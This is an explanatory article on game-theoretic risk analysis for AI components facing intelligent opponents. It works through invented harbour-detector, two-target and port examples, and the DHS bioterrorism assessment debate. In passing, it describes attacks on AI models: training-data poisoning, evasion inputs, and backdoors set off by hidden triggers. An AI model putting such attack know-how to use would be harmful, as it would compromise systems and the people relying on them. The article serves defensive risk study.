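# Game-theoretic risk analysis for AI systems that face intelligent opponents

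## Risk, opponents and games: the ideas needed

Game-theoretic risk analysis uses game theory, the mathematical study of decisions that depend on one another, to estimate the losses a system may suffer when someone is trying to make it fail. Analysts have used it for crime and terrorism. It matters for AI wherever someone wants an AI component, such as an intruder detector, to do its job badly. An AI component is the part of a larger system whose behaviour comes from a trained model. The opponent is an outside party, such as a smuggler or an enemy force; whether an AI system might itself work against its operators is a separate subject.

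Engineers have a mature method for estimating risk, which treats failures as chance events. Game models use much of the same method and differ mainly in how they derive the probability of an attack, so the older method needs to be explained first.

### What a risk estimate contains

Risk analysis usually starts from the definition in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk* (Kaplan and Garrick, 1981). The analyst answers three questions: what can go wrong, how likely it is, and how bad the consequences would be. The answers for each scenario form a triplet (s, p, x), where s describes the scenario, p is its probability and x measures the damage. The risk is the complete list of triplets. Kaplan and Garrick call the same list without the probabilities a hazard. For example, an ocean is a hazard, and the risk of crossing it is much larger in a rowboat than in a liner.

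Many engineers compress the list into one number by multiplying each probability by its consequence and adding the results. TU Delft's textbook page *Definition of Risk* gives this expected value in euros per year. Kaplan and Garrick thought the shortcut misleading. A one-in-ten chance each year of losing €10,000 and a one-in-ten-thousand chance of losing €10 million both come to €1,000 a year, yet few owners would regard them as the same problem. In *Quantitative Risk Analysis*, Paté-Cornell (2025) similarly argues that an expected value may be enough for someone who cares about average losses, but not for a decision maker who gives extra weight to the extremes.

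Kaplan and Garrick use "frequency" for the outcome of repeated trials, which anyone can in principle count, and "probability" for a degree of confidence. They explain degrees of confidence using a basket of coupons numbered 1 to 1,000. Giving an event a probability of 0.632 means being as confident of it as of drawing a coupon numbered 632 or lower. This lets an analyst assign a probability to something that has never happened, which is important when the event is a new kind of attack.

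No list of scenarios is ever complete, as critics of early nuclear risk studies pointed out. Kaplan and Garrick responded by adding a category for "other" scenarios and asking what evidence bears on its probability.

### Hazard models and event trees

A hazard model is a risk model in which every harmful event has a probability that does not depend on anyone's response to the defences. The name comes from natural and technical hazards such as floods and pump failures, and its meaning here is narrower than Kaplan and Garrick's use of "hazard". The event tree is a standard tool for building such a model. The analyst starts from an initiating event, adds branches at each point where a safeguard may work or fail, and gives every branch a probability. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) traces the first large-scale use of event trees to the Reactor Safety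 Study, which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published in 1975. That study also used fault trees, which work back from an undesired outcome to its causes.

Take an AI detector that watches a stretch of restricted water, with a human watch officer behind it. The initiating event is a pleasure boat that strays into the area in fog, and suppose this happens ten times a year. In fog the detector misses one boat in ten. When it does, the officer spots four out of five of the boats it missed. A late response costs €1,000 and a collision, which follows if nobody sees the boat, costs €20,000. With these invented figures the tree has three branches:

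| Branch | Chance per stray boat | Times a year | Loss each time | Expected loss a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector flags the boat | 0.90 | 9 | €0 | €0 |
| Detector misses it, officer sees it | 0.10 × 0.80 = 0.08 | 0.8 | €1,000 | €800 |
| Detector and officer both miss it | 0.10 × 0.20 = 0.02 | 0.2 | €20,000 | €4,000 |

The total is €4,800 a year. Most of it sits in the rarest branch.

The multiplication is valid only if the officer's miss rate is the rate in fog. Paté-Cornell stresses this kind of dependence. The probability of two events together is the probability of one times the probability of the other *given the first*, and an external event such as a flood or a storm can weaken several safeguards at once. Suppose the officer misses only one boat in twenty in clear weather. An analyst who put that figure into the tree would report €1,950 a year, less than half the right answer.

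Paté-Cornell lists operating records, data on similar equipment elsewhere, tests, engineering models and expert opinion as sources for the numbers. For the stray boats, a harbour log and a weather record would supply most of them. Past years are a fair guide to future fog because fog does not respond to the detector.

Researchers are now applying these methods to AI. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025) provides a framework and a workbook for identifying hazards, tracing how each could lead to harm, and recording the assessors' uncertainty. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) likewise treats a risk scenario as a chain of causal steps from a hazard to a harm. Jackson and colleagues object that the classical method assumes engineers can identify the ways a system fails before it fails, an assumption that does not hold for general-purpose AI systems in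 open-ended settings. The objection is weaker for a detector with one job, because its main errors are easy to name (it misses a boat or raises a false alarm), even if their causes are not.

### Contested environments

An environment is contested when an intelligent opponent acts in it to make the system fail. For example, a military targeting system may use an image model to find vehicles, while the enemy hides them under camouflage or sets out decoys. The enemy can do this without access to the model or its software. The National Academies' *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023), a chapter in a study of testing for the US Air Force, counts camouflage, concealment and deception among the attacks that remain possible even where cyber defences are strong.

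Ge and Zhu (2024) give a civilian example in *The Game-Theoretic Symbiosis of Trust and AI in Networked Systems*: an AI system that manages traffic. Attackers can try to disrupt the flow through poisoning, which means adding corrupted examples to the training data, or through evasion, which means shaping inputs so that the trained model misreads them. The operators respond by training the model on examples of attacks and monitoring for anomalies.

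AI components also get worse without anyone intending it. Fog and heavy rain distort what a sensor picks up, dirt builds up on a lens, and a model trained without data from freezing weather will be inaccurate in frost. The National Academies committee uses a single term, "AI corruption", for both these causes and hostile ones. The US Department of Defense directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) similarly defines failure to include malfunctions and coding errors as well as jamming (drowning a sensor in noise), spoofing (feeding it false signals) and decoys. A single category makes sense for someone responsible for the system's performance, because a missed boat is a failure whatever the cause.

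Anyone estimating the risk has to separate chance from intent, though, because the evidence for each is so different. Meng, Wiens and Schultmann (2014) compare the two in *A game-theoretic approach to assess adversarial risks*, adapting a comparison by Parnell and colleagues. Analysts of random hazards have historical data, experiments and shared scientific findings, whereas reliable records on intelligent adversaries are scarce and both sides keep secrets. Unlike with a storm, the defender's measures also influence whether an attack occurs at all.

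The physical cause of an event does not always determine whether to treat it as chance or as an opponent's choice. Fog occurs by chance, but if an intruder waits for a foggy night, the weather record no longer gives the probability that fog and intrusion will coincide.

### Players, strategies and payoffs

In game theory, the *players* are the parties whose choices affect the outcome, here a defender and an attacker. A player's *strategy set* is the list of actions available to that player in the model. A *payoff* is a number that measures how good an outcome is for a given player. A *best response* is the action that gives a player the highest payoff, given what the other player does.

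Meng and colleagues give a small example. The defender picks one of two measures, and the attacker sees the choice and then picks one of two attacks. If the defender picks measure x, the attacks are worth 0 and 1 to the attacker, so the attacker's best response is the attack worth 1, and the defender loses 1. If the defender picks measure y, the attacker's best response is worth 2, and the defender loses 2. A defender who works this out in advance picks measure x. The method is attractive because it forecasts the attack from the payoffs alone, without an estimate of how often attackers used each attack in the past, but the forecast is only as good as those payoffs.

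A player using a *mixed strategy* chooses among actions at random, with fixed probabilities. For example, a guard might roll a die each evening to decide which gate to patrol. This is useful because even an opponent who knows the probabilities cannot tell which gate the guard will patrol on a given night.

In a *game of pure conflict*, also called a zero-sum game, whatever one player gains the other loses. Ge and Zhu report that researchers have framed the robustness of AI models this way, with the AI system on one side and an adversary looking for its weaknesses on the other. The assumption greatly simplifies the mathematics, but it is sometimes false. In a second example from Meng and colleagues, about a railway station, the operator loses 6 units from an attack on rush-hour passengers. One of the two types of attacker they consider wants to overturn the political system and depends on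 public support to do it. The same attack has a payoff of minus 2 for that attacker, so both sides lose.

### The harbour example

Now suppose an intruder, rather than a stray boat, is trying to enter the harbour unseen. An AI detector guards the entrance with a camera and a radar. Its operators can set it to rely mainly on the camera images (the camera-led setting) or mainly on the radar echoes (the radar-led setting). The intruder can disguise the boat, which mostly fools the camera, or jam the radar. The entries below are the chances that the detector misses the intrusion. Like the stray-boat figures, they are invented.

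| | Intruder uses disguise | Intruder uses jamming |
|---|---|---|
| **Detector camera-led** | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| **Detector radar-led** | 0.10 | 0.40 |

The players are the operators and the intruder, and each has a strategy set of two actions. If every missed intrusion counts as a loss of 1 to the operators and a gain of 1 to the intruder, the game is one of pure conflict. Each cell is then also a *conditional risk*, the expected loss for one setting and one attack, given that the attack is attempted. The objection to expected values hardly arises for a single attempt, because there is only one size of loss. The intruder's best response is disguise against a camera-led detector and jamming against a radar-led one. The operators' best response is the radar-led setting against disguise and the camera-led setting against jamming, so neither setting is better against both attacks.

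A test team can fill in the four cells by experiment. It disguises a boat, sends it past the camera-led detector many times, counts the misses, and does the same for the other three combinations. With 100 runs per cell, the typical sampling error is about 5 percentage points where the true rate is 0.50 and 3 points where it is 0.10. Making the runs resemble what a real intruder would do takes skill, and some attacks can't be measured this way at all. The National Academies committee singles out backdoors, which are hidden flaws that an attacker plants through the training data and that only a particular trigger sets off. Nobody can test every possible trigger. Disguise and jamming are easier to measure because a team can stage both.

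What the tests cannot produce is a single figure for the risk. For that, someone has to say how much weight each column deserves. Let q be the share of attempts in which the intruder uses disguise. The chance of a miss is then

- camera-led: 0.50q + 0.10(1 − q)
- radar-led: 0.10q + 0.40(1 − q)

If four in five intruders use disguise, the camera-led detector misses 42% of attempts and the radar-led one misses 16%, so the operators should let the radar lead. If only one in five does, the figures are 18% and 34%, and the operators should let the camera lead. The four miss rates in the table are the same in both cases, and only q, the share of intruders who use disguise, differs. More test runs would estimate those four rates more precisely but would not help estimate q, because the test team chooses the attacks in a trial.

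The harbour has no record of how often intruders choose disguise or jamming, so the table's columns have no weights. If the columns were "fog" and "heavy rain", a few years of weather records would supply the weights for the event tree. In Kaplan and Garrick's terms, each row of the table gives scenarios and their consequences without the likelihoods, so it describes a hazard but not yet a risk. (A yearly figure would also need the number of attempts, but the choice between the two settings does not depend on that.) The question is therefore whether a game model can supply those weights, or a bound on the risk that needs none.

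## Why a fixed attack probability fails against an opponent

One obvious way to estimate the missing weights is to log intrusion attempts. Suppose the harbour's operators do this for a year, and the log is complete because investigators later trace even the intrusions the detector missed. Attackers used disguise in 10% of the logged attempts and jamming in the other 90%. The camera-led detector should then miss 0.50 × 0.10 + 0.10 × 0.90 = 14% of attempts, and the radar-led one 0.10 × 0.10 + 0.40 × 0.90 = 37%. The operators choose the camera-led setting and report a miss rate of 14%.

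An intruder who notices that jamming no longer works will try disguise, which gets past a camera-led detector half the time. Once every intruder has switched, the miss rate is 50%, more than three times the reported figure. The arithmetic and the four miss rates from the trials were correct, but the mix of attacks changed because the operators acted on the log. The same approach would be sound for a hazard such as weather, which does not respond to what the operators do.

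### The independence assumption

The operators treated the mix of attacks as independent of their own setting, as any hazard model does. Let P(a) be the probability that an intruder uses attack a, and let L(d, a) be the miss rate of setting d against that attack. A hazard model gives the risk of setting d as

R(d) = Σ P(a) × L(d, a),

where the sum runs over all the attacks. The same P(a) appears whichever setting the operators choose. If intruders respond to the setting, the right expression is

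R(d) = Σ P(a | d) × L(d, a),

where P(a | d) is the probability of attack a *given* setting d. The independence assumption is that P(a | d) equals P(a) for every d.

This assumption is only that building a flood wall does not change where the rain falls. An event tree can still represent how the wall lowers the chance that water reaches a street.

A log measures P(a | d) only for the setting d that was in force at the time. If the harbour's detector was radar-led that year, the log should be full of jamming, since jamming is the best response to a radar-led detector. Operators who used that log to choose a new setting would be treating a reaction to their old setting as a fixed habit of intruders. Ten more years of records under the old setting would make the estimate for that setting more precise, but would not show how intruders would respond to a different one.

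The error can also reverse the choice between the settings. Against an intruder who always learns the setting and responds to it, the camera-led detector misses 50% of attempts and the radar-led one 40%. The log therefore favours the setting that does worse against an observant intruder. (Operators who switch between settings at random can do better than 40%; the lowest rate they can guarantee in this way is the value of the game.)

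### Attackers who read the risk analysis

A common formula in security work defines risk as threat × vulnerability × consequence. Threat is the probability of an attack, vulnerability is the probability that an attempted attack succeeds, and consequence is the loss from a successful attack. With a threat of 0.2 a year, a vulnerability of 0.5 and a consequence of €1 million, the risk is €100,000 a year. *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts* (Brown and Cox, 2011) uses small invented examples to argue that this formula is unreliable against people who think about what the defender is doing.

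In one example, experts rank five possible attacks from most to least likely, and the attacker learns the ranking. He avoids the top two because the defender may be ready for them, and the bottom two because they may be too unlikely to succeed, so he carries out the middle one. The ranking is self-defeating because whichever attacks the experts put at the top would then have a probability of zero.

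Suppose instead that the attacker has little idea which attacks would work and trusts the defender's experts to know. He attempts whichever attack they rank as most likely to succeed. The ranking is then self-fulfilling, and as Brown and Cox point out, a random number generator would have been just as accurate as the experts. The experts could produce identical estimates in both cases. The attacker's decision rule differs between them, but the formula has no term for it.

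The formula can fail even when the attacker has never seen the analysis. Suppose the chance of success varies from day to day and the attacker strikes only when it reaches some threshold, as the harbour intruder does by waiting for a foggy night. Brown and Cox call this threshold a measure of patience. If the daily chance is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100%, it averages 50%. An attacker who waits for a day with at least a 50% chance succeeds 75% of the time and waits two days on average. One who waits for at least 90% succeeds 95% of the time and waits ten days on average. An analyst who tested the defences on randomly chosen days would report a vulnerability of 50%, which is too low for both attackers.

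### Two targets and an attacker who does research

The most detailed example from Brown and Cox has two targets, A and B, and an attacker who can make only one attack. Both sides initially believe that an attack on A would succeed with probability 0.3 and an attack on B with probability 0.6. A successful attack on an undefended target kills a million people. The defender can protect one target heavily, which cuts the deaths there to 100,000, or protect both lightly, which cuts the deaths at either to 200,000.

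A conventional analysis predicts that the attacker will choose B, because it offers the better chance of success, so the defender should protect B. Suppose, though, that the attacker can find out in advance whether an attack on B would work. There is a 60% chance that the answer is yes, in which case he attacks B and succeeds. There is a 40% chance that the answer is no, and then he attacks A, with a 30% chance of success. The expected number of lives saved is

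- protecting B alone: 0.6 × 900,000 = 540,000
- protecting both lightly: 0.6 × 800,000 + 0.4 × 0.3 × 800,000 = 480,000 + 96,000 = 576,000

Splitting the defence saves 36,000 more lives. The error in the conventional analysis was to assume that the attacker would act on the same information as the defender, and this error could occur without anyone leaking the analysis.

If the attacker's research is weak, the conventional answer is correct. Brown and Cox consider research that can only change the chance that an attack succeeds to 0.4 or 0.8 for B and to 0.25 or 0.35 for A. B remains the better target whatever the attacker learns, so he attacks B and the defender should protect it.

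Brown and Cox also consider an attacker who can find out about both targets and who chooses A if both attacks would work. He attacks A with probability 0.3, B with probability 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42, and otherwise attacks neither. The probability of an attack on A can therefore be 0, 0.3 or 0.4, depending on what the attacker can find out, and all three values are consistent with what the defender knows. They call such a collection an uncertainty set, and recommend choosing the defence with the smallest worst-case expected loss over the set.

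They do not work out that choice for all three cases, but their figures are enough to do it. The table gives expected deaths.

| Defence | Attacker learns nothing decisive | Attacker learns whether B would work | Attacker learns about both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protect A heavily | 600,000 | 612,000 | 450,000 |
| Protect B heavily | 60,000 | 180,000 | 342,000 |
| Protect both lightly | 120,000 | 144,000 | 144,000 |

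Protecting both has by far the lowest worst case, but it results in an extra 60,000 expected deaths if the attacker learns nothing.

Without any defences, the expected loss is 720,000 lives when the attacker can research both targets and 600,000 when he can learn nothing. These numbers do not support well Brown and Cox's claim that the defender faces the lowest risk when the attacker can research both targets, which they base on the fact that he then sometimes decides not to attack. The chance of an attack does fall to 72%, but every attack he makes succeeds. The threat can fall while the risk rises if the attacker drops only the attempts that would have failed.

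### Misleading success rates

Records of past attacks do not solve this problem, as another invented example from Brown and Cox shows. A defender has data on about 2,100 attacks of two types and can improve the defences against only one type. The defender does not know that the attackers belong to two groups.

| | Attack A succeeded | Attack B succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Elite attackers | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 10 of 11 (91%) |
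| Ordinary attackers | 5 of 100 (5%) | 100 of 1,000 (10%) |
| All attackers | 505 of 1,100 (46%) | 110 of 1,011 (11%) |

The defender sees only the bottom row, where attack A looks four times as dangerous. But attack B is about twice as likely to succeed for both elite and ordinary attackers. A has the higher overall rate only because elite attackers have mostly used it, which is an example of Simpson's paradox. If the defender strengthens the defences against A, attackers who switch to B roughly double their success rate. If every attacker switched and the rates in the table stayed the same, the share of attacks that succeed would rise from 29% to 49%.

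The harbour log has the same weakness. A high success rate for jamming might mean that jamming is easy or that the most skilled crews preferred it. The staged trials avoid the problem because the same team carries out both attacks.

### The dispute over a bioterrorism assessment

These examples grew out of a real disagreement. In 2006 the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) completed a computer-based assessment of bioterrorism risk that ranked 28 biological agents by expected deaths. It used an event tree with 17 stages. At 12 of them the attackers made a choice, such as what type of target to attack, and at the other five the authorities had a chance to detect or stop them. Every branch had a probability, including the branches for the attackers' decisions. Experts supplied those probabilities in advance.

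In 2008, the National Research Council's *Description and Analysis of the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk* argued that DHS had made the probability of each attack an input to its analysis when it should have been a result. It considered a scientific discovery that completely changed the estimated effects of one biological agent. The consequences in the tree would change, but the probability that attackers would choose that agent would stay the same.

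Experts could in principle allow for such things, but the National Academies committee said they would have to think through the attackers' entire decision problem, and it saw no evidence that they had. It added that static probabilities are inappropriate when attackers can watch what the defender does and react.

*Improving the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk Assessment*, a later chapter of the same National Academies report, describes three alternatives. One is a decision tree from the attacker's point of view. It treats the defender's actions as chance events, because the attacker cannot be sure of them, and at each of the attacker's decisions it selects the branch with the greatest expected damage.

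The committee also proposed an optimisation model. The defender invests in defences, the attacker sees the investments and chooses the most damaging attack, and the defender then limits the damage with the resources those investments provide. The computer searches for the investments that minimise the damage from the worst attack. The attacker may divide effort among several attacks, and the shares serve as attack probabilities, which game theory calls a mixed strategy.

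The remaining proposal combines game theory with statistics. Because nobody knows the exact payoffs, analysts generate many possible payoff tables at random, solve the game for each one, and count how often each decision comes out best. This guards against overlooking a threat that is almost as serious as the leading one. The National Academies committee noted that nobody had yet shown how long this approach would take to run on problems of realistic size, and that perhaps none of the three proposals was a complete solution by itself.

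*Intelligent Adversary Risk Analysis* (Parnell, Smith and Moxley, 2009) models the same sequence of defender, attacker and defender, and finds that the ranking of risks can change once the attacker is free to choose. This matters more than a change in the size of the estimates, because DHS had produced its assessment to rank threats. Overstating every risk by the same factor would not change their order, but ignoring the attacker's choices might. In the harbour example, an observant intruder likewise reverses the order of the two settings.

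### The reply from DHS

DHS rejected much of this. In its technical review of the committee's draft, DHS (2008) said that the intelligence analysts who supplied the probabilities had discussed and accounted for the terrorists' aims and decision processes, as well as the likely consequences of each choice. On this view, the probabilities already reflected the attackers' intelligence, even though no part of the tree represented it separately. DHS recalled that one committee member had defended this idea at a meeting.

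DHS also questioned the alternatives. A model in which the attacker always picks the most damaging option assumes that he knows which option that is. Bioterrorism involves many steps whose effects are hard to foresee, and the US government could not always predict them with models it had spent a decade building. An attacker chooses according to the damage he *expects* to cause, so a realistic model would need data on what terrorists believe about consequences. DHS said that no such data existed, and that terrorists' aims were too complicated to express easily as a single quantity to maximise.

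DHS also reported that the experts it had consulted disagreed about the right method, and that some thought an analysis without probabilistic risk assessment would have serious shortcomings. It said it had run a simpler analysis in parallel, which scored the threats on several criteria and confirmed 75% to 80% of the priorities. This is some evidence that the ranking did not depend on the details of the event tree. It is weaker evidence that the ranking was right, because two methods that draw on similar judgements about attackers can share the same mistakes.

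### The case for asking experts

Barry Ezell and colleagues made the general defence of the DHS approach in a 2010 article, which prompted Brown and Cox to write theirs. Ezell and colleagues argued that all probabilities are conditional on what we currently know. They saw no fundamental difference between the probability that a pump will fail, which expresses the analyst's present knowledge of pumps, and the probability that a group will attack, which expresses the analyst's present knowledge of the group. They recommended the threat × vulnerability × consequence framework, with intelligence experts supplying the threat estimates.

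Assigning a probability to an attack is defensible. If a probability is a degree of confidence, as Kaplan and Garrick proposed, an analyst can assign one to a human decision as readily as to a mechanical failure. Intelligence analysts may also know things that a simple model of the attacker leaves out, such as that a group has lost its bomb-maker or that its leaders distrust a particular technique. This knowledge is worth using even if it does not fit into a payoff table.

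Ezell and his colleague Andrew Collins also responded to Brown and Cox in a letter. They said it was obvious that intelligence analysts take the terrorists' knowledge into account, and complained that toy examples do not prove the alternative methods would work at full scale.

Brown and Cox (2011), in *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful*, replied that analysts cannot account for information that only the terrorists have. In the example with elite and ordinary attackers, the better the defender's experts understand the combined records, the more confidently they will protect the wrong thing. Even a toy example can disprove the claim that the formula is a useful guide to spending, because the claim is general and one counterexample is enough to refute it.

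Brown and Cox also cited research by the psychologist Philip Tetlock. In their account, it found that expert predictions about political conflict were slightly less useful than random guesses. Ezell and Collins had pointed to a US military programme for predicting crises whose standards were 80% accuracy and 70% precision. Brown and Cox replied by quoting an evaluation of it. According to the evaluation, a naive model could come close to those standards mainly by predicting that whatever was happening would continue, and such a model misses every new outbreak of conflict by definition.

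### Which arguments survive

Ezell and colleagues are right that an analyst can assign a probability to an attack, as the two-target example shows. A defender who knows that the attacker can investigate target B should assign a probability of 0.6 to an attack on B and 0.4 to an attack on A. These are ordinary degrees of confidence, given what the defender knows. The defender needs to know what the attacker might discover and what he would do in each case, but not which discovery he will make. Brown and Cox accept that analysts can model an attacker's future information, and object to probabilities assigned without doing so.

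A defender comparing defences cannot treat the probability of an attack as fixed, because the attackers will respond to a change in defences. An expert who has thought hard about the attackers' aims may give an excellent estimate for today's defences, but that estimate may be useless for deciding whether to change them. Experts could make a new estimate for each proposed defence, but this would multiply the number of judgements, and a single tree in the DHS assessment already involved thousands. A model of the attacker's choice produces a new set of probabilities for each defence from one set of assumptions about his aims and abilities.

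There is still disagreement about how the defender should choose without knowing what the attacker can learn. Suppose the defender thinks it equally likely that the attacker can learn nothing and that he can learn whether B would work. Averaging the first two columns of the table of expected deaths gives 120,000 for protecting B and 132,000 for protecting both, so the defender should protect B. Brown and Cox recommend a cautious rule, which is to choose the option with the fewest expected deaths in the worst column. That column gives 144,000 for protecting both and 180,000 for protecting B, so the defender should protect both. Under averaging, protecting B is better whenever the defender puts the chance that the attacker learns nothing above about 38%. Which answer is better depends on whether the defender has grounds for such an estimate. *Adversarial risk analysis*, a Bayesian method for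 deriving attack probabilities, uses averaging.

DHS's complaint about all-knowing attackers is justified if someone reads the National Academies committee's models as forecasts, because an attacker who is mistaken about consequences will not choose the attack the model predicts. The complaint has less force if the model's purpose is to set an upper limit on damage. If the list of attacks is complete and the damage estimates are correct, nobody can do more damage than an attacker who always chooses the most damaging attack. The committee noted that when an attacker pursues some other aim, the defender does better than the model predicts. It said that its approach would give a conservative estimate and did not require anyone to predict what terrorists would do. An appendix to the report likewise calls its optimisation model prescriptive, meaning that it recommends what to do, and the DHS model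 descriptive.

However, a defender who prepares for the most damaging attack may spend heavily on stopping something no real attacker could carry out, and have less left for cruder attacks that are much more likely. An upper limit on the loss is useful, but it does not show where losses will probably occur.

If experts are bad at predicting what hostile groups will do, that is a reason to distrust their attack probabilities. It is also a reason to doubt models of the attacker, because often the same experts will have to say what the attacker wants and can do. They may find those questions easier, but neither side in this exchange produced evidence that they do.

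Toy examples can also show that the formula sometimes gives bad advice, but not how often it does. *A Comparative Analysis of PRA and Intelligent Adversary Methods for Counterterrorism Risk* (2011) is more useful for this argument because it applies event trees, decision trees, game theory and other methods to the same illustrative problem. It presents the central question as whether to model the attacker's choice as an uncertainty for the defender or as a decision the attacker makes.

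### Concentrating or spreading a budget

Whether a risk comes from chance or from an opponent affects how to spend money as well as how to estimate losses. *Nature plays with dice* (Golany, Kaplan and colleagues, 2009) finds the best way to divide a limited resource among several sites when each unit of spending reduces the damage at a site by a fixed amount. The best policy against chance is to concentrate the resource on the sites where it has the greatest expected effect, while the best policy against an opponent is to spread it to reduce the damage at the most vulnerable sites.

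Suppose a port has two quays. A disaster would cost €100,000 at the east quay and €80,000 at the west quay. The port can divide 60 units of protection between the quays, and each unit reduces the damage at its quay by €1,000. A storm will strike one quay, the west with probability 0.6 and the east with probability 0.4. A saboteur will look at both quays and attack the one where the damage would be greater.

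| Units on east and west | Expected loss from the storm | Loss from the saboteur |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 60 | €52,000 | €100,000 |
| 40 and 20 | €60,000 | €60,000 |
| 33.3 and 26.7 | €58,700 | €66,700 |

If the port faced only the storm, it should put every unit at the west quay, where each one saves €600 on average, compared with €400 at the east quay. But a saboteur would then attack the east quay and do as much damage as if the port had spent nothing. The port's best defence against him is to divide the units so that an attack on either quay would do the same damage, €60,000.

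The plan in the last row, which divides the money in proportion to the possible damage, is not the best against either danger, though many people would consider it fair. Golany and colleagues also found in their general analysis that neither of the best policies matches the proportional rule that organisations commonly use. *Allocating multiple defensive resources in a zero-sum game setting* (Golany, Goldberg and Rothblum, 2012) later treated the case in which a defender has several types of resource that work better at some sites than at others.

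A port that faces both storms and saboteurs has to compromise. Moving from the first plan to the second raises the expected loss from storms by €8,000 and lowers the loss from sabotage by €40,000. If a storm is certain in a given year and sabotage has probability s, the move is worthwhile when €40,000 × s exceeds €8,000, or when s is above 0.2. The port can work out where an attack would fall, but it still needs a rough estimate of how likely an attack is.

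### When a hazard model is good enough

The independence assumption is sometimes close enough to the truth, for example when the opponent cannot observe the defence. If intruders cannot tell whether the harbour's detector is camera-led or radar-led, their choice of attack cannot depend on it, and last year's log may be a fair guide to this year. Such secrecy is hard to keep. The National Academies committee assumed that large investments in defence are bound to be visible, though the ability to limit damage afterwards may stay hidden. Intruders can also learn from failure. If three jammed boats in a row get caught, the fourth crew can infer that the detector is probably camera-led.

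A hazard model also works against an opponent who can observe but cannot adapt. Some smugglers may own a jammer and have neither the money nor the skill to disguise a boat. Others may use jamming out of habit. Most defenders face a mixture, and the harbour figures show how much adaptation the original decision can tolerate. Let a be the share of intruders who learn the setting and respond to it, while the rest keep to the mix in the log. The miss rates are then

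- camera-led: 0.14 + 0.36a
- radar-led: 0.37 + 0.03a

The camera-led setting remains the better choice until about 70% of intruders adapt, but the operators' estimate of its miss rate becomes inaccurate much sooner. If only 30% adapt, the camera-led detector misses 25% of attempts instead of the 14% in their report. The operators would have chosen the right setting but told the harbour authority that it was much safer than it is.

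A defender who revises the assessment faster than the opponent adapts can treat the current mix of attacks as roughly fixed. Suppose operators always choose the setting that suits the latest attacks, and intruders always choose the attack that suits the latest setting. If intruders take ten weeks to notice a change of setting and operators take two weeks to notice a change of attack, the detector is well matched to the attack for 20 weeks of each 24-week cycle and badly matched for four. If attempts are spread evenly over time, the average miss rate is about 16%. If the delays are reversed, it is about 39%, hardly better than leaving the detector radar-led while every intruder jams it.

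Two weeks is optimistic for a harbour that sees a handful of intrusions a year, because the operators must see several intrusions before they can tell a change of tactics from a coincidence. The estimate is more plausible for a spam filter that handles thousands of hostile messages an hour, although the senders can experiment just as quickly.

The weights would not affect the decision if one setting had a lower miss rate than the other against both disguise and jamming. The operators should then choose that setting whatever the intruders do. A hazard model and a game model would lead to the same choice, although they might still give different estimates of how many boats will get through.

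Operators can test the assumption when they change a setting by comparing attacks before and after. If the share of disguised boats stays near 10% for months after the switch to the camera-led setting, intruders are probably not responding. If it climbs, the old log no longer describes their behaviour. However, operators can run this test only after the new defence is in place, and some of the boats they count will already have got through.

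## What number a solved game gives

The harbour's operators want a miss rate they can rely on before they see how intruders respond. They can get one by choosing the detector's setting at random each night. If they pick the right probabilities, an intruder who knows them gains nothing by changing his method of attack.

### Solving the harbour game

Let p be the probability that the detector is camera-led on a given night. The chance of a miss, averaged over the operators' random choice, is

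- against disguise: 0.50p + 0.10(1 − p) = 0.10 + 0.40p
- against jamming: 0.10p + 0.40(1 − p) = 0.40 − 0.30p

An intruder who knows p will pick whichever attack has the higher miss rate, so the operators should make the higher of the two as low as they can. When p is small, jamming is the better attack, and raising p brings its success rate down. Once disguise has become the better attack, raising p further only helps the intruder. The best p is therefore the one that makes the two attacks equally good:

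0.10 + 0.40p = 0.40 − 0.30p, so p = 0.30 / 0.70 = 3/7.

Either attack, or any mixture of the two, then succeeds with probability 19/70, a miss rate of about 27.1%.

This number is the *value of the game*. If p(d) is the probability of setting d, and L(d, a) is again its miss rate against attack a, the general formula is

V = min over p of [ max over a of Σ p(d) × L(d, a) ].

The sum is the miss rate of one mixed strategy against one attack. The maximum is that strategy's miss rate against the attack that does best against it, and the minimum is the lowest such worst-case rate across all mixed strategies. Game theorists call a strategy that achieves this minimum a minimax strategy.

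The intruder can do the same calculation. If he uses disguise with probability q and the operators know q, they will choose the setting with the lower miss rate. His best q is also 3/7, which guarantees him a success rate of 27.1%, so the operators cannot guarantee a lower miss rate however they mix the two settings. (The two probabilities match only because two of the four miss rates in the table are 0.10.) John von Neumann proved in 1928 that the two sides' best guarantees are always equal in a game of pure conflict with finitely many actions.

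The *exploitability* of a defence is its loss against a best-responding opponent minus the value of the game. For a detector that is always camera-led, that loss is 50% and the value of the game is 27.1%, so its exploitability is 22.9 percentage points.

| Defence | Miss rate against disguise | Miss rate against jamming | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always camera-led | 50% | 10% | 22.9 points |
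| Always radar-led | 10% | 40% | 12.9 points |
| Toss a fair coin each night | 30% | 25% | 2.9 points |
| Camera-led with probability 3/7 | 27.1% | 27.1% | 0 |

In this example, tossing a coin gives the operators most of the benefit of the optimal probabilities, so randomising at all matters much more than getting the probabilities exactly right.

### The premises behind the guarantee

*On Game-Theoretic Risk Management (Part Three)* (Rass, 2017) treats the outcome of a solved game as the residual risk, the risk that remains after the defender puts the chosen measures in place. This reading requires that the model include every attack the opponent could make, that the defender's losses be right, that the solution be correct, and that the defender actually play it without the opponent being able to predict each draw.

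An obvious objection is that nobody can write a complete list of attacks for an inventive opponent. An intruder who disguises the boat and jams the radar at the same time might get past both settings, and the 27.1% figure does not cover him. *Defending Against Advanced Persistent Threats Using Game-Theory* (Rass, König and Schauer, 2017) applies the method to long, stealthy hacking campaigns and argues that a defender must know what the attacker can do, but need not know what he wants.

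The losses are estimates, and errors in them carry over into the guarantee. Suppose disguise beats the camera-led setting 60% of the time, not the estimated 50%. An error that large is unlikely but possible with 100 test runs. The operators, still using the camera-led setting 3/7 of the time, would miss 31.4% of disguised boats while believing that they missed 27.1%. Had they known the true rate, they would have used that setting slightly less often and guaranteed a miss rate of at most 28.75%.

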